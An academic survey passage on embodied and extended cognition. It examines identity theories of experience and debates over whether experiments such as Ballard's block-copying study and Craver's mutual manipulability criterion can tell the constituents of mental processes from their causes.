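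A broad definition also has consequences that its defenders may not want. According to Wheeler, Mark Sprevak argued that functionalists must define mental states loosely enough to include Martians who learn at a different speed from humans or whose pains fade at a different rate. If functionalists define belief just as loosely, and drop the condition that Otto must once have accepted what is in his notebook, then a woman who always carries an encyclopaedia, consults it constantly and trusts it would believe everything in it, including what is on pages she has never opened.

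Wheeler does not think that extended functionalism always requires loose definitions. Some abilities, such as coping with damaged or incomplete information, may depend on the detailed organisation of a network of simple units, but a device outside the head could have that organisation too. *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* notes that writers normally trace Clark's tension to a difference between more and less liberal forms of functionalism. If Wheeler is right, the level of detail is not the only difference. He and Shapiro could agree on a very detailed description of human vision and still disagree about whether anything but a human body could satisfy it.

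Another of Rupert's objections does not depend on definitions. Psychologists study abilities that last and develop, such as those that distinguish a five-year-old from a two-year-old, but the system of a person and her notebook exists only while she is using it. Menary answers that a spider catches prey with its web but does not lose the ability when the web breaks, because it can spin another. This explains how a lasting ability can depend on temporary equipment. However, the lasting ability in his example belongs to the spider, which is close to Rupert's point about people.

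Endicott's proposal to define a mental kind partly by its realisers offers a compromise. The definition would include laws that make certain physical states sufficient for the mental state without making any one of them necessary. A human body could then be part of the definition of seeing without every creature that sees needing one. This removes the conflict for kinds such as seeing in general, but not for human vision, which was Shapiro's concern.

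### Constitution that takes time

Another way to avoid choosing between functional roles and particular bodies is to question what constitution is. Philosophers often explain it with a statue and its clay, which makes up the statue at any given moment but does not cause it. On this model, a process that causes changes in another cannot be part of what constitutes it.

Michael Kirchhoff has argued that this is the wrong model for minds. Perceiving takes time, and on his diachronic conception, what constitutes it also unfolds over time. Gallagher (2018), in *New mechanisms and the enactivist concept of constitution*, holds that enactivists need a conception of this kind that includes causal influences in both directions. He would keep the idea that wholes have parts and add these causal relations to it, whereas Bert Leuridan had proposed abandoning constitution.

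Menary quotes Clark's example of two dancers to illustrate the kind of influence he has in mind. Each dancer's movements continually affect her own brain and her partner's movements, and those in turn affect her. Many of these events both cause the dance and are part of it, so showing that a dancer's step caused her partner's turn does not show that the step was outside the dance.

This reply works well against anyone who argues that movement is not a constituent of experience because it causes changes in experience. It does less to show that movement is a constituent, because causal loops are very common. A thermostat's strip affects the air conditioning, which cools the room, which affects the strip. The room and the strip are both part of a process that regulates the temperature, but the room is not part of the strip's expansion. Similarly, a woman's brain, eyes and surroundings may all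 be part of a loop by which she explores her kitchen. Block can accept that and still ask whether her experience is the whole loop or something that happens in one part of it.

The diachronic conception leaves open whether a kind of experience is multiply realisable. It could have several realisers if the loop can run through a hand, a cane or a camera, but not if the experience depends on the detailed timing of one kind of body.

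### Experience as what an organism does

Myin and Zahnoun (2018), in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*, avoid the relation of constitution. They revive the claim that experiences are identical with physical events, but they identify experiences with the activity of a whole organism in its surroundings rather than with brain events. On their view, to feel that a sponge is soft is to squeeze it. The squeezing does not cause or constitute the feeling, because the two are the same thing, just as Clark Kent and Superman are the same person.

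Myin and Zahnoun also conclude from the logic of identity that there can be reasons to identify experience with activity, but no further explanation of how the activity gives rise to the experience. Similarly, astronomers can give reasons to believe that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, based on when and where each appears, but nobody can explain why Venus is identical with itself. Myin and Zahnoun think something seems to be missing because nobody can live through an experience and observe it from outside at the same moment.

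Myin and Zahnoun identify experience with activity mainly because the features of the two match. The feeling of softness fades when a person stops squeezing, and if she squeezes too hard, she feels the hardness of her other hand instead. An organism also has needs and a point of view, which would explain why experiences matter to those who have them. But one would also expect the features to match if squeezing were a cause of the feeling. Myin and Zahnoun themselves mention that putting on glasses changes what a short-sighted person sees in predictable ways, and few people would infer that the glasses are part of her experience. Identifying experience with activity removes the question of how the two are related, but only once one has settled which activity, and how much of it, the experience is. The paralysed volunteers' seeing, for instance, must have been some activity that needs no muscles.

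Myin and Zahnoun think Putnam's argument from multiple realisability misses the point, because it compares two descriptions, "in pain" and "in such and such a physical state". They claim that this toothache, as the person feels it, is the same event as something an observer could describe. On their view, whether octopus and human pains belong to one type depends on which similarities people care about for a given purpose. This resembles Kim's view of pain in general and raises the same question of why such different activities should all be pains. Myin and Zahnoun would answer that people class these activities together because the activities are alike in ways that matter to people.

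They also doubt that minds have as many possible realisers as functionalists suppose. The same computation can run on many kinds of hardware, so anyone who thinks cognition is information processing will expect it to have many realisers. If cognition is instead coordination between an organism and its surroundings on many scales at once, perhaps only living things are capable of it. A computer could then simulate cognition without having a mind, just as a simulated storm is not wet. They present this as a question to investigate and don't claim to have shown it.

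Their theory gives experiences causal powers, but none beyond those of the bodily activity. If a woman's feeling that the sponge is soft is identical to her squeezing it, then the feeling has exactly the same effects as the squeezing, and Kim's exclusion argument does not apply.

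## Can experiments tell constituents from causes? The debate from 2012

Myin and Zahnoun avoid the question of constitution by identifying experience with activity. Anyone who keeps mental processes distinct from bodily ones still needs a way to find out which bodily processes are parts of mental processes and which only cause them. Biologists face the same problem with any organ. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver set out how he thought they solve it.

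Biologists change a part and see whether the whole behaves differently, and they change what the whole is doing and see whether the part responds. Neuroscientists have done both in studying touch. In the 1960s, they vibrated the skin of monkeys' hands and found cells in the brain's touch area that fired in time with the vibration. In 1998, Ranulfo Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to compare the speeds of two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those cells. The monkeys made the comparison as well as before. Together, these results are strong evidence that the cells are part of the process by which monkeys tell vibrations apart.

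Craver called this two-way dependence mutual manipulability. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, formulate his criterion in three clauses. What a part does is a constituent of what the whole does if and only if:

1. The part's activity lies within the whole's activity in space and time.
2. Some possible intervention on the part changes what the whole does.
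3. Some possible intervention on the whole changes what the part does.

An intervention is, roughly, a manipulation that affects the outcome only through the thing manipulated. Clause 1 is necessary because things can affect each other without being parts of each other, as two children on a seesaw do. Clause 2 excludes by-products, such as the sound of a heartbeat. A faster pulse changes the sound, but muffling the sound does not change the pulse. Clause 3 excludes background conditions. For example, people reach less accurately when gravity is stronger or weaker than usual, but reaching does not change gravity.

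Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote Craver as holding that a part is relevant if both kinds of manipulation work and irrelevant if neither does. They read this as an "if and only if", but his wording does not cover cases in which only one kind works, such as gravity.

### Why the criterion looked promising

Carlos Zednik in 2011 and David Kaplan in 2012 proposed using Craver's criterion to decide whether cognition extends beyond the brain. The dispute had stalled because each side relied on a mark of the cognitive that the other rejected. Craver had developed his criterion for biology in general, so neither side could call it biased. It also specified what experiment to run, so scientists might be able to settle the dispute.

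Kaplan hoped that the criterion would also keep too much from counting as part of the mind. Gillett et al. (2022) describe the danger of "cognitive bloat", in which everything that influences thinking becomes part of it. Kaplan used the criterion to exclude gravity and the local rise in blood flow that follows neural activity. He argued that preventing this rise could not change the activity, because the rise comes slightly later. He cited no experiment in which the rise had been prevented.

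His position was not quite consistent. He said that passing the test was enough to make something a constituent but that failing it ruled nothing out, yet he ruled out gravity because it failed. Baumgartner and Wilutzky point out that a test that can only show that something is a constituent would favour those who think cognition extends beyond the brain, since their critics could never use it to show that something is not one.

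### Copying coloured blocks

Kaplan's main example was the block-copying experiment that Clark had also discussed. In *Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) studied how people use short-term memory when they can choose how much to rely on it. The screen showed a pattern of coloured blocks, a supply of loose blocks and an empty workspace. Participants used a mouse to copy the pattern into the workspace as quickly and accurately as they could, while the researchers recorded their eye movements.

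Someone relying on memory would look at a block in the pattern and remember its colour and position, then look at the supply to pick up a matching block and at the workspace to put it down. That takes two eye movements between areas per block. If she remembered two blocks at a time, which most people can easily do, she would need to look at an eight-block pattern only four times.

Participants looked at the pattern as many as 18 times. Their most common method, looking twice for each block, took about 3 seconds per block, while working from memory took about 1.5 seconds. They chose the slower method even though the researchers had told them to be quick. Pelz concluded in his dissertation on the experiments, *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, that people balance memory against eye movements according to how demanding each is.

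The researchers tested this explanation by making the pattern harder to look at or easier to remember. When they moved the pattern 70 degrees away from the workspace, the average number of looks per block fell from 1.3 to 1.0. When all the blocks were the same colour, so that participants could remember whole shapes, it fell to 0.7.

They also changed the colour of a block while a participant's eyes were moving towards the pattern. When participants were about to copy that block but had not yet picked one up, they looked at the pattern for only about 50 milliseconds longer than usual. When they were already holding the matching block, they looked for about 129 milliseconds longer. People therefore seem to remember a colour only while they need it, though only three participants were measured.

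In another version, participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen and took about three times as long. Ballard and his colleagues concluded that eye movements are "an integral part of the economical execution of the task". The word "economical" matters because people could still copy the blocks without moving their eyes.

The results seem to meet two of Craver's clauses. Giving someone blocks to copy changes her eye movements, as clause 3 requires, and holding her eyes still changes her copying, as clause 2 requires. Kaplan concluded that the criterion gives an objective basis for counting eye movements as constituents of the task, which would mean that a mental process has a part outside the brain.

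This argument leaves out clause 1 because the two sides dispute whether eye movements lie within the mental process, so neither can assume it. Baumgartner and Wilutzky therefore consider only clauses 2 and 3 on Kaplan's and Zednik's behalf. But without clause 1, the criterion would also make each child on the seesaw a constituent of what the other is doing.

Kaplan also applied a stricter standard to the heart than to eye movements. Stopping someone's heart ruins her ability to recognise objects, so the heart seems to pass clause 2. Kaplan excluded it because stimulating the heart does not change that ability, and a constituent should make a difference both when experimenters inhibit it and when they stimulate it. The experiment that had people keep their eyes still tested only inhibition, so by the same standard eye movements have passed only half of clause 2.

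### Why every manipulation is fat-handed

Suppose a doctor tests a pill but also gives each patient who takes it a long, reassuring talk. If the patients improve, nobody can tell whether the pill helped. Her manipulation is fat-handed, meaning that it changes two variables by separate routes. Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue that every manipulation that changes both a mental process and one of its parts is fat-handed. Their argument, applied to clause 3 and the copying task, runs as follows:

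1. Copying supervenes on its parts, so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes.
2. Copying is not identical with its parts.
3. A whole and its parts do not cause changes in each other, because constitution is not causation.
4. An intervention on copying, meant to test whether a part responds, must affect that part only by way of copying.
5. An experimenter tells someone to start copying. This changes the copying, so by step 1 it also changes some part.
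6. By step 2 these are two changes, and by step 3 neither causes the other. So the instruction produces them by separate routes.
7. By step 4, then, the instruction is not an intervention of the required kind. The same is true of anything else that changes the copying.

Clause 3 of Craver's criterion requires an intervention of exactly this kind. If no such intervention is possible, nothing is a constituent of copying.

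Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrated their general proof with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. During the folding, potassium flows out of certain cells, the pressure in them drops and their tissue collapses. A touch brings about the folding and the release of potassium together, because the release is a stage of the folding rather than an effect of it.

The argument applies to processes in the brain as well as to eye movements, so it helps those who think that cognition is entirely in the brain less than it first seems to. If eye movements are not part of copying, the two can cause changes in each other, and holding the eyes still would then be an ordinary intervention on a cause. By the same argument, if copying is distinct from the neural activity that realises it, nobody can intervene on copying and thereby change that activity, so neurons are not constituents of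 copying either.

Only dualists and eliminativists could welcome this result, because dualists think the mind is not made up of physical processes and eliminativists think there are no mental processes. Baumgartner and Wilutzky instead conclude that Craver's criterion is too strict.

### A looser criterion and a rival model

The obvious remedy is Woodward's amendment, under which an intervention on a state may also change its supervenience base. Clauses 2 and 3 could then allow fat-handed manipulations, which change two things at once, provided that the two are related by supervenience. Both neurons and eye movements could pass this test.

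But applying the proviso requires an answer to the disputed question. Someone who thinks eye movements are part of copying will say that they belong to its supervenience base, so holding the eyes still is a permissible fat-handed manipulation. Someone who thinks copying supervenes on the brain alone will say that holding the eyes still first changes a cause and then its effect. Both can apply the looser criterion to the same data and confirm what they already believed.

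The looser criterion has another problem. Suppose a street lamp and a shop sign always come on together. The sign might be wired into the lamp, or each might have its own sensor that responds to dusk. If only dusk switches them on, the two arrangements look the same. Similarly, the instruction to start copying might separately cause the mental process and the eye movements, with neither being part of the other. A model with only common causes fits the data as well as a model with constituents, and the same is true if neural activity replaces the eye movements.

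Baumgartner and Gebharter found that Woodward's amendment also has an unwanted consequence. If a whole and its part can each be used to change the other, the amended definition makes each a cause of the other. Bert Leuridan had accepted this result for Craver's original criterion, and regarded constitution as a kind of causation that runs both ways. Baumgartner and Gebharter preferred to add the condition that one thing causes another only if it is possible to change the first and see the second change strictly later. A part and its whole change at the same time, so neither counts as a cause of the other.

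They also proposed indirect evidence for constitution. If the lamp and the sign had separate sensors, someone would sooner or later manage to switch one on without the other. If nobody ever does, despite trying in many different ways, the best explanation is that they are connected. Likewise, if everything that changes a mental process also changes some member of a set of physical processes, the best explanation is that the set constitutes the mental process.

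This is a sensible way to argue that a mental process has physical constituents, but it is much less useful for locating them. If everything that changes copying also changes something in the brain, then it also changes some member of a larger set that includes both the brain processes and the eye movements. The evidence therefore cannot favour the brain processes alone over the larger set. To exclude eye movements, one would have to show that they affect copying without being part of it, which is the original dispute.

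Baumgartner and Wilutzky think the choice between models is therefore pragmatic, and that scientists must decide which virtues they want a theory to have. The model with constituents explains why nobody can change the whole without changing a part, and predicts that nobody ever will. The model with only common causes is simpler, since it has the same causal relations and no constitutive ones, and it fits psychologists' habit of treating the body as a cause. Baumgartner and Wilutzky expect each side to prefer the virtues that favour its own view, which would lead to another stalemate, this time over which virtues matter most.

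### What data can and cannot refute

Baumgartner and Wilutzky reach a three-part verdict:

- Data can refute a specific constitutive claim, such as the claim that eye movements are part of copying blocks. Experimenters would have to show, for instance, that they can change the two independently. Volunteers who could see while paralysed refuted the claim that eye movements are part of every case of seeing.
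- Data cannot refute the bare claim that some mental process has some constituent outside the brain. However many candidates fail, others remain.
- Data cannot conclusively establish any specific constitutive claim, because a model with only common causes always fits as well.

Claims that something exists are usually easy to establish, even when they are hard to refute. A single black swan establishes that black swans exist, though no number of white swans could refute the claim. The bare claim that the body sometimes constitutes cognition is harder to test, because data can neither refute it nor conclusively establish even one case.

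The opposing view, that every mental process takes place entirely in the brain, is in the same position. Establishing it would require ruling out every external candidate, and refuting it conclusively would require establishing a single external constituent. So if the verdict is right, it counts equally against claims that experiments have shown cognition to be in the head and claims that they have shown it to extend.

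However, the verdict concerns *conclusive* evidence, which science often does without. For example, no finite number of observations establishes a law of nature beyond doubt. Baumgartner and Wilutzky treat constitution differently because a good experiment can isolate a cause from everything else that might produce its effect, whereas no experiment can isolate a whole from its parts. This difference is real, but constitutive claims can still be supported in the way many respectable theories are, by explaining the data better than their rivals.

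### The premise that mental processes are distinct from their parts

The argument depends heavily on step 2, that copying is not identical with its parts. If copying were the organised activity of its parts, the instruction to start copying would not produce two changes by separate routes. Baumgartner and Wilutzky do not defend step 2 in detail. They say it seems "exceedingly plausible" in the case of the mental, and they assume it.

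Step 2, the thesis that mental states are higher-level kinds, rests mainly on multiple realisability. So the stronger the argument from multiple realisability, the harder it is to find out by experiment what a mental process consists of. This is awkward for extended functionalists such as Clark, because the thesis that allows a notebook or an eye movement to be part of a mental process also means that no experiment can conclusively show that it is.

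Kim's exclusion argument uses the same premise in a similar way. Kim inferred that a pain distinct from its neural base would be a second cause of the same wince, and Baumgartner and Wilutzky infer that a mental process distinct from its parts is a second effect of the same instruction. One reply to Kim can therefore be used here too. If Fodor is right that every particular mental event is a physical event, the instruction produces one event that belongs to two types, and the separate routes connect types, not events.

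Baumgartner and Wilutzky treat the mental process and its parts as types of behaviour, and define a causal route as a series of variables. Whether there are two routes then depends on how finely one divides up what happens, much as it does when philosophers ask whether killing and murdering are two events or one.

An identity theorist can reject step 2, but she still has to decide whether the activity that is identical with copying includes eye movements.

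### Replies

In the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini responded to a later version of the argument, which Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini had published in 2017. He argued that scientists routinely change parts by changing wholes, and wholes by changing parts, so any argument that this is impossible must contain a mistake. Piccinini thought the mistake was to count one route as two. When someone pushes a cart full of groceries, she also pushes the milk in it, but she does not push twice. The push causes the cart to move, and the milk moves because it is part of what she pushed. He called this a mixed path, with one causal link and one constitutive link. He also pointed out that Craver's definition of an intervention on a part differs from Woodward's.

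Baumgartner answered in the comments that Craver's definition also rules out separate routes, so the difference does not matter. He then listed his assumptions and asked Piccinini which he rejected. If Piccinini thought the whole was identical with its parts, the problem would disappear, but constitution would then just be identity and need no theory of its own. Otherwise, he had to explain what a mixed path was. Piccinini replied that mixed paths were not a new idea, since Woodward and Kim had both discussed paths that combine causation with other kinds of dependence.

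Piccinini is surely right that it would be odd to describe what happens to the cart as two separate pushes. His mixed path is a natural way to describe what scientists do when they already know what the parts are, but it is less helpful when they do not. Suppose a dog's lead is tied to the cart. Pushing the cart pulls the dog along, and if the dog runs, the cart moves. The dog is not part of the cart, but someone who knew only that each could move the other might draw a constitutive link between them. Eye movements could be related to copying in the way the milk is related to the cart, or in the way the dog is.

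In the same discussion, Mark Couch defended mutual manipulability as a way of finding constituents, though not as an account of what constitution is, and Piccinini agreed. Aizawa had already argued, in reply to another contributor, that the criterion is useless for either purpose if no manipulation can meet its conditions. He also reported that he and Carl Gillett were developing an alternative, on which scientists test claims about composition by combining independent results from counting and measuring. Chemists, for example, might establish what a molecule consists of in this way, without manipulating the whole molecule to see how its atoms respond.

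Felipe Romero, whose paper had criticised Craver's formulation, wanted to keep the idea but use a weaker notion of intervention. Beate Krickel suggested that a whole and its parts may change at different times, so they can be causally related after all. Changes in an engine, for example, come before changes in the car's motion. She admitted that this does not fit every case, since a car's wheels turn at the same time as it moves. In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Krickel also examined Kaplan's proposal and concluded that mutual manipulability alone cannot decide whether cognition is extended.

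*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* (2017) is more optimistic. It treats mutual manipulability as a case of continuous reciprocal causation, in which two things keep influencing each other, and argues that a cause in such a system can also be a constituent, so the criterion can mark the boundaries of the mind. This removes step 3 of Baumgartner and Wilutzky's argument, which depends on constitution being something other than causation. But the cart and the dog also influence each other continuously, so a further condition would be needed to exclude the dog.

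Craver himself later revised the criterion. None of these replies shows that the blocks experiment settles whether eye movements are part of copying, though several clarify how scientists identify parts in less disputed cases.

### A prediction that failed

Experiments can count against embodied theories in other ways. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002 that people understand sentences partly by preparing to act. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They were quicker when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement towards the body after "Courtney handed you the notebook". Psychologists called this the action-sentence compatibility effect, and many cited it as evidence for embodied accounts of language.

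Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, tried to reproduce the effect in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). Eighteen laboratories tested more than 1,000 participants in total, enough to detect even a small effect, and found an average effect close to zero.

*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in the field, offers a partial defence. In almost every laboratory the results formed two clusters, one with quicker matching movements and one with slower ones. The procedure was also complicated, because participants heard the sentences, had to decide on each trial whether to respond at all, and received a signal telling them which way to move. Some feature of this procedure may have reversed the effect on some trials. But the original hypothesis was that matching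 movements would be quicker, and a theory that is compatible with both results predicts very little unless someone can say in advance when they will be slower.

Even if the effect had been reliable, it might not have meant what psychologists thought. *Sentence-based mental simulations* (2022) points out that the test sentences often ended with words such as "to you" or "to Andy". Participants may have responded to the direction in those last words without simulating the action the whole sentence described.

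The failed replication does count against the psychological hypothesis that understanding a sentence about an action reliably speeds up a matching movement. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* (2025) still calls the effect "essential evidence of embodied cognition", but acknowledges that it is unstable.

The failure to find an effect weakened constitutive claims much less. Even a large effect would have shown only that understanding a sentence influences movement, which could also be true if the two are separate processes. The failure does not settle the question either, because preparing to act might be part of understanding a sentence without making the hand any quicker. The proposed constituents were processes in the brain's motor system, so the result has no direct bearing on whether anything outside the brain is part of understanding.

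Stephen Goldinger and colleagues had drawn a harsher conclusion in 2016, before this replication, calling embodied cognition "theoretically vacuous with respect to nearly all cognitive phenomena". Farina replied in *Embodied cognition: dimensions, domains and applications* (2021) that the approach had led to valuable research on vision, robotics and sport, and that Goldinger's group had considered too narrow a range of embodied theories and mental abilities. An approach can lead to valuable research by suggesting what to measure, as this one did when Ballard and his colleagues recorded people's eye movements as well as their answers. But psychologists who believe that the body only causes changes in cognition would have had equally good reason to run that experiment, and would have predicted the same result.

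## Constitution as a place in a causal chain, from 2018

The charge of fat-handedness assumes that an experimenter studying a process sometimes has to act on the whole of it. *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (Harinen 2014, in print 2018) proposed that the experimenter only has to act on the event that starts the process. To find out how a bicycle's brakes work, she squeezes the lever and watches whether the cable moves, then pulls the cable and watches whether the pads press on the rim.

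Harinen therefore described braking by its input, force on the lever, and its output, pressure on the rim. A part belongs to the braking if it lies causally between them, so that the input changes the part and the part changes the output. The cable passes this test. A mudguard fails because, although loosening it can jam the brakes, squeezing the lever doesn't loosen it. The speedometer fails because, although its reading falls when someone squeezes the lever, switching it off doesn't change the pressure on the rim.

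Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, built on this idea. They agreed with their critics that a whole and its parts cannot cause changes in each other. For example, saying a sentence does not cause someone to say its first half. But they argued that experiments on parts and wholes do not require such causation, because each experiment acts on one stage of a process and detects a change at a later stage.

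### Touching a worm on the head

Their main example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. To show that a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML is part of the process, researchers would need four things:

1. When they touch the worm but silence ALML, the worm does not back away, or does so differently.
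2. When they stimulate ALML directly, the worm backs away.
3. When they touch the worm and it backs away, they detect activity in ALML.
4. The activity they silence or produce in the first two experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity they detect in the third.

Craver and his colleagues call this the matched interlevel experiments criterion. They included the fourth condition because the input may change a part in one way while a different change in that part affects the output. A touch makes ALML fire faster, and extremely fast firing can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair can't kill it. Without the fourth condition, ordinary firing might seem to be a step in a process that leads from touch to cell death.

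The criterion is sufficient for constitution but not necessary. If a surgeon removes one of a person's kidneys, the other usually keeps the concentration of her blood steady, although both were regulating it before. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals, also fails the test. Pedalling cannot drive the bicycle without it, but pedalling does not change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket does not drive the bicycle. Craver and his colleagues still count the bracket as a constituent.

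They also claimed that to be a constituent of a process is to lie causally between its input and output, and that the process "just is" the organised activity of the parts in between. The charge of fat-handedness depends on the premise that a process is distinct from its parts, and this view comes close to rejecting that premise.

Describing a process by its input and output also resembles the way functionalists describe a mental state by its causal role. Another animal might retreat from touch using quite different cells, and ALML would still be a constituent of this worm's retreat. Craver and his colleagues say that their account applies to particular processes and has yet to be extended to types. This is another reason not to infer from the paralysed volunteers that eye movements are never part of seeing.

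### Eye movements in the new scheme

In *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate*, Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) applied the new criterion to block copying, as their co-author David Kaplan had done with the old one. The input is the instructions, the starting arrangement of blocks and the signal to begin, and the output is the participant's performance. Once participants begin, their eyes keep returning to the pattern, as the third condition requires. Keeping their eyes still slows them down, which meets the first condition. So the eye movements lie between the input and the output, and Gillett and colleagues conclude that a process outside the brain can do work that psychologists usually assign to the brain's working memory.

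But the experiments don't meet the second condition. Gillett and colleagues describe no case in which moving a participant's eyes made her copy blocks. It is hard to imagine one, because steering someone's eyes towards a pattern would give her no reason to copy it. The other two experiments are still good evidence that eye movements affect how people do the task, which few people on either side doubt.

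Arm movements are a bigger problem, since they also lie between the signal to begin and the finished copy. The philosopher Beate Krickel suggested counting only behaviour that would qualify however experimenters defined the task's inputs and outputs. Participants could have described the blocks aloud instead of moving them with a mouse, so arm movements do not count. Gillett and colleagues think eye movements plausibly still do. But participants could also copy the blocks with their eyes fixed on the centre of the screen. If that is another version of the task, eye movements are excluded too, and if it is only interference with the usual version, we need a reason why replacing the mouse with speech is different.

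### Must an opponent accept the end points?

Someone who thinks cognition happens only in the brain can accept all these results and choose different end points. She might say the mental process starts when signals from the eyes reach the brain and ends when the brain sends a command to the hand. Moving the eyes would then only supply the input, much as Noë's photographer carries her camera to the right place.

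Participants look at the pattern repeatedly, which complicates this move. After the first signals arrive, the brain commands the eyes to move, they move, and new signals arrive. This happens many times before the last block is in place, so the eye movements still lie between the first signal and the last command to the hand. To exclude them, the opponent has to divide the task into a series of short mental processes, each beginning with new signals and ending with a new command.

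She may have good reason to do that. In a game of chess by post, the letters lie causally between the first move and checkmate and are part of how the game takes place, but nobody would say that the postal service is part of either player's thinking. Someone might reply that eye movements are different because people shift from moment to moment between looking and relying on memory. But a chess player might also write down more analysis if the post became slower. The causal facts about looking are compatible with treating the task as one long process or as many short ones.

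*A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle for NCC research*, a paper on the neural correlates of consciousness, describes a similar problem within the brain. A rat uses its motor cortex to run through a maze, and it can't run the maze if researchers damage that region. This doesn't show that the motor cortex is part of the rat's spatial memory, since it may only connect the memory to the running by which researchers detect it. Similarly, the brain processes that a person needs to report an experience may not be part of the experience. The paper concludes that mutual manipulability presupposes a solution to this problem.

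The problem is worse for experiences than for worms, because everyone can see when a worm is touched and when it backs away. When a woman presses a sponge, her saying "soft" is a convenient output, but Block would say that the feeling comes earlier and could occur without any report. If the input is her decision to press, her finger movements lie between the input and the report. If the input is the arrival of signals from her skin, only the movements that follow those signals lie between the input and the report.

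Gillett and colleagues say that the criterion is neutral and that scientists set the boundaries through inquiry. The criterion is neutral about what lies between two events, an advantage over the earlier debate, but no experiment of this kind can show which two events begin and end a mental process.

### Three readings of "between"

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), Lorenzo Casini and Michael Baumgartner, who had pressed the fat-handedness objection, argued that the new account abandons Craver's original aim of making constitution a different relation from causation, in which part and whole depend on each other. In the new account, the input affects the part and the part affects the output, but nothing changes the process itself. Touching the worm starts its retreat, but changing how it responds to touch would mean rewiring its nervous system.

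Their second complaint is that the criterion never excludes anything. In 2007 Craver used mutual manipulability to argue that the rise in blood flow during a mental task is not part of the task. A merely sufficient condition cannot support that conclusion, because something that fails it may still be a constituent, as the bracket is supposed to be. Baumgartner and Casini add that this favours the defenders of extended cognition, because the criterion could support their claims but never refute them. They mention a 2022 argument by Smart that a wearable holographic device, and the holograms it displays, are constituents of a person's predicting the structure of a protein.

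They also distinguish three things "causally between" might mean:

- *Path.* The input can affect the part, and the part can affect the output. The recording experiment and either of the other two are enough to show this, so the criterion asks for more than it needs. On this reading, the missing stimulation experiment doesn't matter for block copying.
- *Process.* The input actually affects the output by way of the part on some occasion. This requires more than a path. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and very low testosterone makes hair grow, but if the drug cannot lower testosterone far enough, it never makes hair grow in this way.
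- *Modulation.* The part either lies on the path or influences how the path works, as the bracket does.

On the process reading, they argue, even the full set of matched experiments can give the wrong answer. They construct a system in which the input also has a second route to the output, and background conditions determine which links work:

| Background | Does the input affect the part? | Does the part affect the output? | Experiment that succeeds |
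|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, the part is active anyway | Yes | Silencing the part |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulating the part |
| 3 | Yes | No | Starting the process and recording the part |

All three experiments succeed and the part's activity matches, but in every background where the input affects the output, it does so only by the other route. Researchers can avoid the mistake by keeping the background constant, blocking the other route and checking whether the input still affects the output. The example shows that the criterion is not strictly sufficient, but it is less worrying for block copying, where participants did the same task on the same display whether or not they could move their eyes.

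The modulation reading has a different fault in admitting too many constituents. If the bracket is a constituent of cycling because pedalling would not work without it, then so are gravity, moderate temperatures and the friction of the road. Craver and his colleagues could not exclude these by limiting constituents to parts of the bicycle, because they had dropped the requirement that a constituent be part of some larger thing. Applied to the mind, this reading would bring back the problem of cognitive bloat, since oxygen in a participant's blood would be a constituent of her copying, although copying blocks does not put the oxygen there.

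Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, No De-Coupling. It says that the constituents of a process are the members of a smallest possible set of its spatial and temporal parts such that nothing can change the process without changing at least one of them. The theory distinguishes constitution from causation and gives a reason to exclude the bracket, because whatever makes the bicycle move need not change its bracket. It also allows both kidneys to be constituents, since each can belong to a different smallest set.

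The theory doesn't settle the dispute about eye movements, though, because, like the first clause of Craver's original criterion, it applies only to parts of the process in space and time. Baumgartner and Casini say that mechanists take it for granted which things are parts, which is reasonable for a bicycle but not for a mind.

### Does anything remain besides causes?

Statisticians call the relation that the matched experiments detect causal mediation, as when a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) examined classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, and concluded that the new criterion reduces constitution to mediation. In her view, experiments that meet the criterion establish only that one event affects another by way of a third, and nobody needs to add that the third is a constituent.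 She attributes the power of mechanistic explanations to scientists' sophisticated ways of investigating complicated causes, not to constitution being a separate relation.

Craver and his colleagues had already noticed the match with mediation in 2021, and called it "a desired outcome, not a result to be shunned". Harinen was also untroubled, thinking that if constitution is partly a matter of causes, it poses no special metaphysical puzzle.

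They could also reply with an analogy. York is on the railway line from London to Edinburgh because track joins it to both cities, but no extra track joins York to the line. In the same way, ALML's place in the retreat depends entirely on causes and effects, yet ALML causes only later stages of the retreat, not the retreat as a whole. So one can still distinguish being part of a process from causing it. Şerban is right that the experiments provide evidence only of causes. But once someone has fixed the two ends of a process, facts about causes can also be facts about its parts, and no separate evidence of constitution is needed.

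### Sensorimotor skill as the thing to explain

Lee and Millar (2025), in *Mechanisms of skilful interaction*, use the mechanists' framework to defend the sensorimotor theory of perception. They propose that the theory defines perceptual experience as skilful interaction between a perceiver and her surroundings, while scientists look for the mechanisms responsible. If feeling that a sponge is soft consists of squeezing it with the right expectations, the mechanisms include those in the brain, those that move the fingers and those that let the sponge compress. Some constituents of the experience are then outside the body, almost by definition.

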